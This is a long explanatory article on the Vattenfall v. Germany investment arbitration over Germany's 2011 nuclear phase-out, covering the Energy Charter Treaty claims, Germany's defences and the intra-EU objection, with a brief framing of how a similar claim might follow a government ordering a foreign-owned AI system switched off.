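# Vattenfall v. Germany: the investment treaty claim over the nuclear phase-out, and what it implies for halting foreign-owned AI

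## What was closed, and how can a company sue a state over it?

*Vattenfall v. Germany* was an international arbitration over the closure of nuclear power plants. Vattenfall, an electricity company wholly owned by the Swedish state, began it in May 2012, nine months after a German law closed two reactors it ran near Hamburg. The company relied on the Energy Charter Treaty (ECT), a multilateral agreement that protects foreign investment in the energy sector, and filed its claim with the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*, the case record of the UN's trade and development body, puts the claim at 4.7 billion euros. The two sides settled in 2021, before the arbitrators had ruled on whether Germany owed anything, and Vattenfall received 1.425 billion euros.

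This kind of proceeding is called investor-state dispute settlement (ISDS), in which a foreign investor sues a state directly for breach of an investment treaty. The case is relevant beyond the energy industry because it concerned who pays when a government stops a technology it considers too dangerous and a foreign company owns the machines. A government that ordered a foreign company to switch off an AI system (an AI halt) might face a similar claim. How closely the two claims would resemble each other depends on what Germany stopped and which promises it had made to whom.

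### The plants

Vattenfall had stakes in three German reactors. It ran two of them, Krümmel and Brunsbüttel, both on the Elbe. *Power problems* (2009), a timeline by the German international broadcaster DW, puts its share at half of Krümmel and two thirds of Brunsbüttel. The German utility E.ON owned the rest of both. E.ON also ran the third reactor, Brokdorf, and owned 80% of it, while Vattenfall owned the other 20%.

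Neither of the two reactors that Vattenfall ran was producing electricity when the law closed them. Brunsbüttel had been off the grid since July 2007 and Krümmel since July 2009.

Both plants had incidents on the afternoon of 28 June 2007. Three weeks later, the state ministry for social affairs and health (MSGF) had to explain them to a special committee session of the regional parliament, in its *Zwischenbericht über die Vorkommnisse bei den Kernkraftwerken Brunsbüttel und Krümmel* (2007). At Brunsbüttel, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, a short circuit occurred during work on E.ON's nearby high-voltage switching station, and the plant lost its connection to the grid. At Krümmel, a transformer caught fire and smoke got into the control room. Vattenfall was slow to tell the public about the incidents. Within a month, the head of its nuclear division had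 lost his post and the chief executive of its European subsidiary had resigned.

Brunsbüttel restarted on 1 July 2007 and ran for about two weeks. DW's *Nuclear Troubles* (2007) reported that Vattenfall then shut it down on government orders so that state inspectors could examine substandard fastenings near the reactor. The plant never generated electricity again. Krümmel needed almost two years of repairs and restarted on 19 June 2009. On 4 July another transformer short-circuited while the reactor was running at about 1,200 megawatts. The automatic shutdown briefly disturbed Hamburg's power supply, putting out some 1,500 of the city's 1,750 traffic lights. Vattenfall ordered two new transformers and, Nuclear Engineering International reported, did not expect to restart the reactor before April or May 2010. Krümmel was still idle in March 2011.

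The law took away Vattenfall's chance to restart the two reactors. Both plants still had the right to generate a good deal of electricity, and the company was preparing to use it. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out Put to the Test in International Investment Arbitration?* (Bernasconi-Osterwalder and Hoffmann, 2012) cites Vattenfall's statement that it had put some 700 million euros into the reactors in recent years in the belief that they would run again. It also quotes the company's 2011 accounts, which show a charge of 10.5 billion Swedish kronor, about 1.19 billion euros, for the lost value of the plants and for higher provisions for dismantling them and handling their fuel. The chance of a restart is harder to value than a plant in full operation, and its value depends on how Germany had rationed nuclear power since 2002.

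### From an allowance to a closing date

German reactor licences originally had no end date. After the 1998 election, a new government of Social Democrats and Greens made ending nuclear power one of its main aims and negotiated the terms with the utilities, partly to avoid lawsuits over compensation. The German text of a later constitutional court ruling, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Die Dreizehnte Novelle des Atomgesetzes ist im Wesentlichen mit dem Grundgesetz vereinbar* (2016), gives the most detailed history of what followed. The government and the utilities reached a deal in June 2000, and parliament made it law in April 2002.

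The 2002 law named no closing dates. It gave each reactor a residual electricity volume, meaning an amount of power that the reactor could still generate from 1 January 2000 onwards. Once it had generated that amount, its right to operate lapsed. The negotiators had worked out the volumes with a formula:

allowance = years left of a standard 32-year life × (reference output × 1.055)

The reference output was the average of the plant's five best years between 1990 and 1999. The negotiators chose 32 years because they assumed a plant would normally recover its cost and earn its owners a reasonable profit in that time. Krümmel had started commercial operation in March 1984, so at the beginning of 2000 it had a little over 16 years left. Its allowance was 158.22 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours each), or about 9.7 TWh for each remaining year.

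A utility could also move volume from one plant to another, normally from an older one to a newer one. This let companies close their oldest reactors early and run newer ones for longer without changing the total volume.

A plant uses up none of an allowance like this while it is off the grid. Brunsbüttel turned 32 in February 2009, a year and a half after it had last produced electricity, but reaching that age had no legal effect under the 2002 law. The plant could still generate its remaining 11 TWh whenever it came back. With a fixed closing date, the owner of an idle plant loses production every day, and whatever the plant has not generated by that date is lost unless another plant can generate it instead.

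After the 2009 election, a coalition of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats kept the phase-out in principle but wanted to use nuclear power for longer as a "bridging technology". Its amendment of December 2010, the 11th to the Atomic Energy Act, raised the plants' allowances by about 1,804 TWh in total. This figure assumed that reactors that had started up by 1980 would run for eight more years and younger ones for fourteen, or twelve on average. In return, the operators signed a contract in January 2011 to pay part of the extra profit into an energy and climate fund, with the first payments due that year.

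On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power supply and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and several reactor cores partly melted. Within days the German federal and state governments took the seven oldest reactors, Brunsbüttel among them, off the grid for a three-month safety review. The government then asked two bodies for advice. The Reactor Safety Commission, a panel of nuclear engineers and scientists, reported in May that a tsunami of that kind was practically impossible in Germany and that German plants had sturdier backup power than Fukushima. Two weeks later an ethics commission said the accident had changed how people perceived the risks of nuclear power, but not the risks themselves. It still recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade, because less risky alternatives existed.

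The Bundestag followed the ethics commission. It passed the 13th Amendment on 30 June 2011, and the law came into force on 6 August. It cancelled all the volumes of 2010, and for the first time it gave every reactor a latest closing date. From then on a plant had to stop when it had used up its 2002 volume or when its date arrived, whichever came first. For eight of the 17 reactors, including Krümmel and Brunsbüttel, the date was 6 August 2011 itself. The other nine had dates between the end of 2015 and the end of 2022. For the plants in which Vattenfall held shares, the numbers in the court's judgment look like this:

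| Plant | Vattenfall's share | Volume under the 2002 law | Volume added in 2010, cancelled in 2011 | 2002 volume unused on 6 August 2011 | Latest closing date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krümmel | half | 158.22 TWh | 124.16 TWh | 88.25 TWh | 6 August 2011 |
| Brunsbüttel | two thirds | 47.67 TWh | 41.04 TWh | 11.00 TWh | 6 August 2011 |
| Brokdorf | one fifth | 217.88 TWh | 146.35 TWh | plant still running | 31 December 2021 |

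Krümmel's 88 TWh made up two thirds of all the electricity that the eight closed reactors had left over from 2002, and equaled about nine years of operation at the yearly rate in the formula. Much of this was left because of the transformer fire. Had Krümmel run normally from the summer of 2007 to the summer of 2011, it would have used roughly 40 of those 88 TWh. Without its own long outage, Brunsbüttel would have used up its entire 2002 volume by about the end of 2009, before either the extension or Fukushima. The outages cost Vattenfall years of revenue, but they also left it with much more unused volume to lose when the dates came in.

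The 13th Amendment still let owners transfer leftover volume from a closed plant to a running one. How much this helped depended on what else a company owned. The Federal Constitutional Court's English translation of its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) records that the reactors still allowed to run would in all probability use up their own 2002 volumes before their shutdown dates, and that E.ON and a third utility, EnBW, had spare capacity. Vattenfall could use some of its leftover volume through its one-fifth share of Brokdorf and try to sell the rest, but E.ON and EnBW were the only likely buyers and had no reason to buy unless the price suited them. RWE, the fourth big nuclear utility, had a related problem with a large volume that the 2002 law had assigned to it for a plant that was already shut.

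### How an investor sues a state

A company can bring a claim against a government before an international tribunal only if the government consents. Investor-state dispute settlement (ISDS) is unusual because governments consent in advance, in a treaty, to claims from investors they do not yet know. The Energy Charter Treaty (ECT) began in the early 1990s as a project to tie the energy industries of the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe to Western markets. Governments signed it in 1994, it took effect in 1998, and around fifty states joined. Each promised energy investors from the other states certain protections, above all compensation for expropriation (a taking of property, or a measure that destroys its value) and fair and equitable treatment. In Article 26, each also consented to let investors enforce those promises themselves before an international tribunal.

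The ECT is unusual because it has so many members and covers a single industry. Most investment treaties bind two states and cover investments of every kind. Germany and Pakistan signed the first in 1959. By 2012, Bernasconi-Osterwalder and Hoffmann report, there were more than 2,800, and Germany had signed 139, more than any other country, presumably to protect its own companies' factories abroad. Investors made little use of the treaties for decades, and almost all of the nearly 400 claims known by 2012 dated from after 1997.

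An investor accepts the state's offer by filing a request for arbitration. The ECT lets it choose among several sets of rules, including ICSID's. It does not have to try the national courts first, as older international law would normally require, and it may use both routes at the same time. ICSID's *Order of the Tribunal Taking Note of the Discontinuance of the Proceeding* (2021), which closed the case, shows that ICSID received Vattenfall's request on 14 May 2012 and registered it on 31 May. Vattenfall had used the procedure before, in a 2009 claim against Germany over the environmental permit for a coal-fired power station in Hamburg.

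ICSID administers cases, and arbitrators decide them. It keeps the register, supplies a secretary and a hearing room, and steps in when the parties cannot agree on the arbitrators. There are usually three, chosen for that one case. Each side names one, and the third, who presides, is either agreed on by both sides or appointed from outside. Vattenfall chose Daniel Price, an American, and Germany chose Vaughan Lowe, a British professor of international law. ICSID ran two ballots for president between October and December 2012, but neither produced a name both sides accepted. It was about to impose one when the parties settled on Albert Jan van den Berg of the Netherlands. The tribunal was complete on 14 December, seven months after the request for arbitration. Four weeks later Price resigned, after Germany had repeatedly asked about his disclosures, and in February 2013 another American, Charles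 Brower, replaced him.

Bernasconi-Osterwalder and Hoffmann object to this way of picking judges. They argue that each party expects its own arbitrator to lean its way, and that a panel formed for one case has no duty to follow earlier decisions, so neither governments nor investors can predict the outcome. They wrote for two German campaign groups and are open about their position. Their point about predictability is still fair, and it matters to a government considering a law, which has to guess the cost of a claim years before anyone knows who will sit on the tribunal.

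If the investor wins, the usual remedy is money. The award does not repeal the law, and nobody expected the arbitrators to order Krümmel restarted. In its final order, the tribunal wrote that the dispute was over whether the owners should be compensated for closing their plants before the end of their economic life, following a democratic decision to stop, and not over whether Germany should have nuclear power plants. The distinction may feel less clear to the government, since having to pay several billion euros changes the decision it faces.

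The last step is collecting the money, and an ICSID award is easier to enforce abroad than most court judgments. A German court's judgment against Germany is binding in Germany, but whether it can be enforced elsewhere depends on each country's law. The ICSID Convention, the treaty that set up the centre, requires each of its more than 150 member states to enforce the sums in an award as if they were a final judgment of its own courts. Neither side can appeal on the merits. They can only ask a second ICSID panel to annul the award for a few serious defects, such as the tribunal exceeding its powers. A state like Germany would usually pay voluntarily, but if a state refuses, the investor can ask the courts of another member state to seize its property there. The Convention keeps the ordinary rules of state immunity, which protect embassies and most other public property, so the investor has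 to look for commercial assets.

### Why Vattenfall and not the others

The ECT protects investors of one member state in the territory of another. RWE, E.ON and EnBW were German companies with German plants, so the treaty gave them no protection against their own government. The legal blog Dispute Resolution Germany noted at the time that Vattenfall was the only non-German operator of nuclear plants in the country.

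Vattenfall and E.ON each owned half of the Krümmel reactor, and the same sentence of the law closed it for both on the same day. Oddly, their legal options differed. Vattenfall could ask three arbitrators in Washington for compensation under a treaty, while E.ON could rely only on the German constitution. E.ON lodged a complaint with the Federal Constitutional Court in November 2011.

Only one of the five claimants, the parent company Vattenfall AB, was Swedish. The other four were two German subsidiaries and the German partnerships that operated Krümmel and Brunsbüttel. Because foreign investors often work through local companies, the ECT and the ICSID Convention let a local company count as foreign if investors from another member state control it. Vattenfall was the managing partner at Krümmel, but E.ON owned half of that partnership. Germany disputed the tribunal's jurisdiction over the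 claimants on several grounds.

Bernasconi-Osterwalder and Hoffmann see the arrangement as a privilege, since the foreign owner keeps every domestic remedy and can try again elsewhere if those fail. Vattenfall used both routes, and filed its own constitutional complaint in 2012. But its general counsel, Anne Gynnerstedt, said the company "saw no other way of obtaining compensation", in a statement that the International Economic Law and Policy Blog reproduces in *The Vattenfall Investment Arbitration* (2016).

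Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with the constitutional complaint. But Vattenfall had reason to doubt that the court would hear the complaint. German constitutional law had long denied property rights to companies controlled by the German state, on the ground that the state cannot both owe fundamental rights and claim them, and it was unclear in 2012 how the judges would treat a company owned by a foreign state. They admitted Vattenfall's complaint, expressly as an exception, in December 2016, when the arbitration was in its fifth year.

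## What did Vattenfall say Germany had breached, and how did Germany answer?

Vattenfall claimed that the 13th Amendment breached the Energy Charter Treaty in five ways. According to the closing order published by ICSID, the company alleged that Germany had unlawfully expropriated its investments, failed to keep obligations it had entered into with the claimants, denied them fair and equitable treatment, acted unreasonably and in a discriminatory manner, and failed to offer them "the most constant protection and security". Germany denied every breach and disputed the tribunal's jurisdiction in several respects. When the main hearing opened in October 2016, pv magazine's *Nuclear fallout* (2016) reported that the government considered the claim "inadmissible and unfounded". The tribunal never ruled on the five allegations.

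Most of the detailed argument is not public. Páez-Salgado (2021) notes in *A Battle on Two Fronts* that neither side's written submissions have been published. In *The State of Play in Vattenfall v. Germany II*, written two years into the case, the International Institute for Sustainable Development complained about the secrecy and argued that ICSID's rules did not prevent publication. The hearing was more open, since both sides agreed to stream all but the confidential parts. The closing order also names every witness and expert, often with the subject of their report, which gives a fair idea of what the two sides disputed.

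A later case helps to fill the gap. Azienda Elettrica Ticinese, a utility owned by the Swiss canton of Ticino, holds about 16% of a coal-fired power station at Lünen, near Dortmund. A German law of 2020 requires the plant to close by 2031 without compensation, and the company sued under the same treaty as Vattenfall. Its law firm, Luther, had acted for Vattenfall. The firm defending Germany is named after Sabine Konrad and Maximilian Pika, two lawyers who had represented the government against Vattenfall. Azienda Elettrica Ticinese's *Memorial* (2024) and the Federal Republic of Germany's *Counter-Memorial* (2025) are both public and deal with the same treaty duties. They are good evidence of how the two sides probably argued over Krümmel and Brunsbüttel, but not proof. Investor-State Law Guide's *Azienda Elettrica Ticinese v. Federal Republic of Germany* still listed the coal case as pending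 in June 2026.

### Closing the plants or paying for them

In paragraph 9 of the closing order, the arbitrators described the dispute as being about compensation, not about "whether Germany should or should not have nuclear power plants". Vattenfall had said much the same about its claim in a statement quoted by the International Economic Law and Policy Blog: "We are not questioning the decision to phase out nuclear power in Germany."

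This seemingly neutral wording suits the investor somewhat better than the state. A government that relies on its power to regulate argues that it owes no compensation for a legitimate closure law, so an investor cannot accept the law and still claim compensation. Germany argued this in the coal case. When the Swiss company said it did not contest the need to cut emissions, Germany answered that "the opposite is true", because the only measure the company was challenging was the climate law itself. The Vattenfall tribunal wrote its paragraph in November 2021, after the settlement, and did not rule in it on who was right.

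### Expropriation

Article 13 of the treaty covers both outright seizure and measures "having effect equivalent to nationalization or expropriation". A state may expropriate only in the public interest, without discrimination, under due process of law and with "prompt, adequate and effective compensation". The 13th Amendment provided no money for the owners. If it amounted to an expropriation, it was almost certainly unlawful, so the main dispute is over whether it was an expropriation at all.

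Germany never took over the plants. Vattenfall kept its shares, the buildings and the duty to dismantle them, so it had to claim indirect expropriation. Tribunals judge such claims by how much of the investment's value or use the owner has lost. Azienda Elettrica Ticinese lists several versions of the test. In *RENERGY v. Spain* (2022) the tribunal required a "total or near total" loss of value, while in *AES v. Hungary* (2010) a loss "in whole or significant part" was enough.

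Vattenfall argued that a nuclear power plant exists to generate electricity, and that Krümmel and Brunsbüttel could never do so again from 6 August 2011. Germany could answer that the plants kept part of their value, because the owners could still transfer the unused electricity volumes from 2002 to other reactors. Vattenfall's damages calculation had treated a portion of those volumes as worthless. In June 2019, the company told the tribunal that it had sold that portion, and two months later it reduced its claim by the sale price. *Recommendation Pursuant to the Request by ICSID Dated 8 May 2020* (Siblesz, 2020) describes the sale. Siblesz, then head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, was advising ICSID on Germany's attempt to remove the arbitrators. The sale shows that the volumes had some value, though a price agreed eight years later is a poor guide to what they would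 have sold for in 2011.

Germany also disputed what should count as the investment. Páez-Salgado reports that at a hearing in November 2020, Germany's lawyers contrasted German constitutional law, which treats each plant as property, with the arbitration, which concerned Vattenfall's investment in an energy company. Nuclear power was only one of that company's lines of business. The lawyers were arguing about damages, but the point also matters for expropriation. Vattenfall completely lost two investments if each reactor counts as one, but only part of an investment if it is the whole company, which also burned coal and sold heat. Tribunals seldom call a partial loss an expropriation.

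Brokdorf was by far the weakest part of the claim because the reactor could run for ten more years. A tribunal would probably not have called that a near total loss for Vattenfall, which owned one fifth of the reactor.

### The police powers doctrine

Under the police powers doctrine, regulation for public welfare is not a compensable expropriation if it is proportionate, non-discriminatory and made in good faith, even if the investor loses everything. "Police" is used in its old sense of keeping public order, health and safety. The reasoning is that the owner of a dangerous business always held it subject to the state's power to stop the danger. Germany relied heavily on the doctrine in the coal case, and very probably also did so against Vattenfall.

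Investors' lawyers have a serious reply, based partly on the treaty's wording. Article 24 contains an exception for measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health", but the drafters expressly excluded the investment chapter from it. Azienda Elettrica Ticinese concludes that a state therefore cannot cite health as a reason not to pay compensation. It also cites *Santa Elena v. Costa Rica* (2000), in which the tribunal held that an environmental purpose did not change the duty to compensate. Another source it cites is a paper by Christoph Schreuer, an Austrian scholar and one of Vattenfall's experts, who argues that a legitimate measure can still be an expropriation.

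Neither point is decisive. Costa Rica had formally expropriated land for a nature reserve, which is very different from regulating an industry. As for Article 24, Germany treats the doctrine as a rule of customary international law, and the treaty requires tribunals to apply international law alongside its own text. On this reading, the doctrine helps define what counts as an expropriation under Article 13 rather than creating an exception to it, so Article 24 does not affect the doctrine. Germany could also point to the preamble of the Energy Charter Treaty, which refers to an urgent need for environmental measures "including the decommissioning of energy installations" but does not specify who should pay for them.

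Parliament passed the closure law about half a year after extending the same plants' lives, which raises the question of whether the law fits the doctrine. Germany had a strong case that it acted in good faith, because a reactor accident had happened in a rich industrial country, the government took advice, and parliament voted. But neither advisory commission had found a new danger. Vattenfall could argue that a state which closes a plant because the public no longer wants it is making an ordinary policy choice and should pay for it. However, legislatures routinely decide how much risk of a rare disaster people must accept, and they are allowed to change their minds after seeing an accident.

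It was harder for Germany to show that the closures were proportionate. It let nine reactors run for another four to eleven years but gave Krümmel and Brunsbüttel no extra time, although neither was operating. Germany could also have ordered the same closures and compensated the owners, as the Swiss company argues about coal.

Earlier promises also matter. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), a case about a Californian ban on a petrol additive, the tribunal accepted that general regulation for a public purpose is not expropriation unless the government had given the investor specific commitments not to regulate. This exception seems to divide Vattenfall's claim in two. Germany cancelled the 2010 volumes when they were a few months old, which put the owners back where they had been under the 2002 law. That fits fairly well within the general rule. The 2002 volumes came out of a negotiation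 in which the utilities accepted the end of nuclear power in return for a fixed amount of generation, so making 88 TWh at Krümmel unusable there is much closer to going back on a bargain.

### Two reactors that were not running

Krümmel and Brunsbüttel were already offline when the 13th Amendment passed, although Páez-Salgado writes that the law shut down operations at both plants. The earlier shutdown was probably Germany's best factual argument, because a claimant has to show that the breach caused its loss. If faults or the regulator's refusal to allow a restart would have kept the plants off the grid anyway, the amendment cost their owners much less than the lost output suggests.

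The list of experts shows that the two sides argued about this at length. Vattenfall filed one report on the plants' "technical status" and another on "reliability". German law requires the holder of a nuclear licence to be reliable, and the authorities can act against one that is not. The incidents of 2007 made this an obvious point for Germany to attack. Germany called several nuclear engineers and Wolfgang Cloosters, an official from the federal environment ministry. In February 2018 it also tried to add a new document about safety and maintenance at Brunsbüttel. The tribunal refused, partly because the document concerned a recent event and had no bearing on anyone's conduct in the years at issue.

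Vattenfall did not have to prove that the plants would certainly have restarted, because a fair chance of restarting a reactor has value. A buyer in early 2011 would have paid for that chance, at a discount. Restarting Krümmel would have been worth a lot, since it had about nine years of generation left from its 2002 volume and nearly thirteen more from the 2010 extension, but by March 2011 the restart was already about a year late. Brunsbüttel had only about two years of its 2002 volume left, so a costly restart made much more sense with the extension than without it.

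The causation argument is less damaging than it looks, because the volumes were transferable and did not expire during an outage. Even if Krümmel had never run again, its 88 TWh would have been worth whatever another operator would pay, and an operator with no closing date would probably have paid more than one whose reactor had to stop by 2022. So the law could have caused a loss even to the owner of a broken plant. But the more Vattenfall relied on the sale value of the volumes, the harder it became to say that the law had left it with nothing.

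### Obligations entered into with the investor

The last sentence of Article 10(1) requires each state to observe "any obligations it has entered into" with an investor or its investment. Lawyers call this an umbrella clause because it brings promises made outside the treaty under the treaty's protection. If it applies, a state that breaks a contract with the investor also breaks international law.

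Tribunals ask whether the state made a commitment to the particular investor or only passed a general law. In the coal case, Azienda Elettrica Ticinese argues that the clause should cover permits that serve the function of a contract where domestic law does not allow an actual one. Germany answers that such clauses are meant for contractual obligations, that domestic law determines whether an obligation exists, and that the promise must have induced the investment.

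The phase-out agreement of June 2000 was better support for Vattenfall's claim than a coal permit. Germany clearly took the agreement seriously, since it commissioned a separate report on it from Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Federal Constitutional Court. The report is not public. Germany's natural argument is that the agreement was a political understanding which parliament then turned into a statute, and that no government can contract away parliament's right to change a statute. Vattenfall could reply that the utilities had given up something of value in exchange, so the agreement worked like a contract whatever its legal form.

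The operators' contract of January 2011 on the energy and climate fund was more formal, but it mainly set out the operators' obligations to the state. It could be evidence that the operators had paid for the extension, or at least agreed to. It is much weaker evidence that Germany promised never to withdraw the extension.

### Fair and equitable treatment

Vattenfall probably had its best chance under the fair and equitable treatment standard. Article 10(1) obliges each state to create "stable, equitable, favourable and transparent conditions" for investors and to give their investments "fair and equitable treatment" at all times. Tribunals most commonly test whether the state created a legitimate expectation, whether the investor relied on it when investing, and whether the state then defeated it. Unlike an expropriation claim, this claim does not require a near total loss.

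The extension of December 2010 looks like a textbook case of a state encouraging investors to rely on its policy. The German constitutional judges later used similar reasoning when they held that owners who had invested because of the extension deserved some compensation. A few weeks after that ruling, a post on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog (2016) applied the point to the arbitration, arguing that the operators could feel encouraged to invest after the extension and did not have to expect a reversal within the same legislative period. The timing makes this argument stronger. The Social Democrats and Greens had opposed the extension, so any investor could see that it might not survive a change of government, but it was much harder to foresee that the coalition that had passed it would undo it within the year.

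The expectation was strong, but Fukushima came barely three months after the extension, and Vattenfall can have relied on the extension only for money it committed in that time. The repairs at Krümmel after the 2007 fire came earlier, so for those the company had to rely on the 2002 volumes, which had been in place for nine years. Germany could also argue that Vattenfall can hardly have expected nuclear power to last indefinitely, since it entered the German market around 2000, while the government was negotiating the first phase-out.

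In the coal case, Germany argues that fair and equitable treatment guarantees only a short list of protections, that the sentence about stable conditions is merely declaratory, and that states keep their right to regulate. Azienda Elettrica Ticinese takes the opposite view and quotes the tribunal in *Encavis v. Italy* (2024), which reasoned that the drafters put more weight on stability because energy investors commit capital for decades to assets they cannot move.

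It is hard to predict how a tribunal would have decided Vattenfall's claim, since two later tribunals applied the Energy Charter Treaty to changes in German wind power regulation and reached opposite results. An ICSID tribunal awarded the Austrian construction group Strabag and its co-claimants 240 million euros after Germany overhauled its rules for offshore wind. According to IISD's *First ICSID award against Germany* (2025), the tribunal found that the overhaul had breached the investors' legitimate expectations and amounted to a creeping expropriation. Another tribunal unanimously rejected a claim of 353 million euros by Irish and German wind investors, as Mealey's reported in *Tribunal Dismisses Wind Power Investors’ 353M Euro Claim Against Germany* (2026).

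### Unreasonable or discriminatory measures

Article 10(1) also forbids a state to impair an investment by "unreasonable or discriminatory measures". A measure is usually reasonable if it has a sensible connection to a rational policy. Ending nuclear power after Fukushima passes that test fairly easily, even if the safety experts saw no new danger. Vattenfall looked for evidence of the government's thinking. In 2016 it obtained the transcript of an interview Chancellor Angela Merkel had given the previous November, and the tribunal admitted it over Germany's objection.

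The discrimination half of the claim was more promising. Discrimination means treating similar investors differently without a good reason, and Azienda Elettrica Ticinese cites *Kardassopoulos v. Georgia* (2010) for the rule that no one has to prove intent. The 13th Amendment applied the same transfer rule to every company, but E.ON and EnBW had reactors with room for extra volume, while Vattenfall had little. Vattenfall could also challenge the choice of plants, because the law let E.ON's Grafenrheinfeld reactor run until the end of 2015 even though it was about two years older than Krümmel.

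Germany could reply that E.ON owned the other half of Krümmel and lost it on the same day, so the law was hardly aimed at a Swedish company. Krümmel's years of outages also gave parliament a reason to treat it differently from a working reactor. In the coal case, Germany argued that tribunals should not second-guess every detail when a legislature balances several aims. That seems right for small differences between plants, but the transfer rule is harder to defend because the difference it made was not small and parliament could have foreseen it.

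### Constant protection and security

The last of the five allegations, that Germany had failed to provide "the most constant protection and security", was the least likely to succeed. This duty traditionally concerns physical harm. A state must take reasonable care to protect a foreign factory from a mob, for example, or from its own soldiers. Nobody had attacked Vattenfall's reactors. Some tribunals have extended the duty to legal security, and the Swiss coal investor relies on this wider reading. But if every damaging change in the law is a failure of protection, the duty adds almost nothing to fair and equitable treatment. Vattenfall probably included the allegation because it took little extra work.

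### The nuclear fuel tax

Vattenfall also made two claims about a tax on nuclear fuel. Germany had introduced the tax at the end of 2010, alongside the extension, and kept it when it cancelled the extension. On 10 January 2013, Germany asked the tribunal to dismiss both claims under ICSID's Rule 41(5), which allows quick dismissal of claims "manifestly without legal merit". Germany presumably relied on the treaty's exclusion of taxes from most of its investment protections.

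The tribunal heard the motion in Washington in June and rejected it on 2 July 2013. It found only that the tax claims were not manifestly without merit, which is an easy test for an investor to pass, and that it needed fuller submissions from both sides.

In June 2017 the Federal Constitutional Court published a ruling that the tax was void from the start. Operators got their money back, and the tribunal had Vattenfall report what the Brokdorf partnership had received. Brokdorf was the only one of the three plants still running and loading fuel. The ruling also increased the calculated lost profits from Krümmel and Brunsbüttel in the main claim, because those reactors would have earned more without the tax. Both sides' valuation experts filed new reports on the effect.

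### Could German companies claim as foreign investors?

Germany's most important objection to jurisdiction, apart from its argument from EU law, concerned the four German claimants. The Swedish parent owned Vattenfall GmbH, which owned a nuclear subsidiary, which held the shares in the two partnerships that ran the plants. The German companies' standing depended on Article 26(7) of the treaty, which treats foreign-controlled local companies as foreign for the purposes of the ICSID Convention.

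Germany read that provision narrowly. According to Shiralkar (2021) in *Vattenfall Dispute Settled*, Germany argued that Article 26(7) lets such a company take part in ICSID proceedings but gives it no rights of its own under the treaty. The claimants could then recover only in proportion to the parent's shareholding. Shiralkar thinks this leads to an absurd result, a claimant with nothing to claim, and points out that the tribunal in *Eskosol v. Italy* did consider the substantive rights of a local company. He also explains that the rule exists because some countries make foreigners invest through a local company, and investors should not lose their protection by obeying. But the majority in *PV Investors v. Spain* observed that the foreign parent could bring a claim anyway, with the local company as its investment, which makes Germany's position somewhat less absurd.

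Considerable money was at stake because the Swedish parent did not own all of the plants. Shiralkar describes it as majority shareholder of the other claimants, but E.ON owned half of the Krümmel partnership. Based on the unused volumes of 2002, the two partnerships had together lost 99 TWh of generation at their own plants, of which Vattenfall's share was only about 51 TWh. If the partnerships could claim their full losses, much of the award would have benefited E.ON, a German company with no rights under the treaty. Germany's objection was therefore mainly about the size of the claim. The Swedish parent could have continued alone even if Germany had won completely on this point.

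In October 2018, two years after the main hearing, the arbitrators sent the parties eight questions, seven of them about the German subsidiaries. Among other things, they asked whether a German company owned by another German company still counts as foreign-controlled or is simply part of the investment. Siblesz (2019), in *Recommendation Pursuant to the Request by ICSID Dated 24 January 2019*, called the problem complicated and noted that no earlier tribunal seemed to have examined it.

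A version of it has since come up in the unsuccessful wind case, where three of the six claimants were German companies, according to the case summary *Mainstream Renewable Power Ltd and others v. Federal Republic of Germany*. A majority of that tribunal accepted jurisdiction, which gives some support to Vattenfall's side. But because the claim failed, the arbitrators did not have to decide how much a partly foreign-owned company can recover.

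Germany also argued that the treaty did not cover the subject matter of some claims. The Vattenfall tribunal decided only one of the jurisdictional objections, the one based on EU law, which it rejected in August 2018. It expressly left all the others for later.

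## Could a Swedish company sue Germany when both states are in the EU?

The tribunal said yes in August 2018, but three years later the EU Court of Justice, which is the final authority on EU law, said no. Neither could overrule the other, so an investor's chance of being paid now depends largely on which country's courts it goes to.

Germany argued that EU law bars an investor from one member state from bringing arbitration against another, an argument lawyers call the intra-EU objection. All five claimants were companies from EU countries, so if Germany was right, the tribunal had no power to hear any part of the claim.

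### Why EU law objects to arbitration

If each national court interpreted EU law alone, the law would come to mean different things in different countries. The EU treaties prevent this mainly through two rules. Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets any national court ask the Court of Justice what a provision of EU law means, and courts of last instance must ask. Article 344 forbids member states from settling disputes about the EU treaties in any way the treaties do not provide for. Under what the Court calls the autonomy of EU law, no international agreement may change who decides what that law means.

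Arbitrators do not fit into this system. If an investor challenges a national law that carries out an EU directive, the tribunal may have to decide what the directive required, and if it gets this wrong, nobody can refer the question to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. EU law also requires member states to assume that each other's courts respect their common rules, whereas investment treaties exist largely because investors do not trust foreign courts.

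The Court first applied this reasoning to an investment treaty in a dispute over health insurance. Slovakia had stopped private health insurers from distributing their profits, and Achmea, a Dutch shareholder in one of them, sued under a 1991 treaty between the Netherlands and Czechoslovakia. Arbitrators sitting in Frankfurt awarded Achmea just over 22 million euros. Because they sat in Germany, Slovakia could ask the German courts to set the award aside, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice referred the question to the Court.

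On 6 March 2018 the Court of Justice of the European Union announced in *The arbitration clause in the Agreement between the Netherlands and Slovakia* (2018) that the clause was incompatible with EU law. The treaty required arbitrators to take account of the law in force in the state concerned and of other agreements between the two countries. EU law falls into both categories, so the arbitrators might have to interpret it. They could not refer questions to the Court of Justice because they were not a court of a member state. German judges could review the award only on narrow grounds, such as public policy, so they might not catch a mistake about EU law. The Slovak Ministry of Finance expected to pay nothing and predicted in *Slovakia won a dispute with Achmea* (2018) that the ruling would affect every investment treaty between two EU members.

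It was much less clear whether the ruling affected the Energy Charter Treaty. The Court had repeated that the EU may join an agreement that sets up an international court, as long as the arrangement respects the autonomy of EU law. It had also pointed out that member states, not the EU, had concluded the treaty in *Achmea*. The EU, by contrast, is itself a party to the Energy Charter Treaty.

### Germany objects after six years

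The European Commission was the first to bring EU law into the Vattenfall case. According to ICSID's *Decision on the Achmea Issue* (2018), the Commission asked to intervene in July 2015 and filed a written submission that September. Germany asked the tribunal to assess the Commission's arguments on the tribunal's own initiative but did not adopt them, and in August 2016 it told the arbitrators that these "are not the arguments of Respondent".

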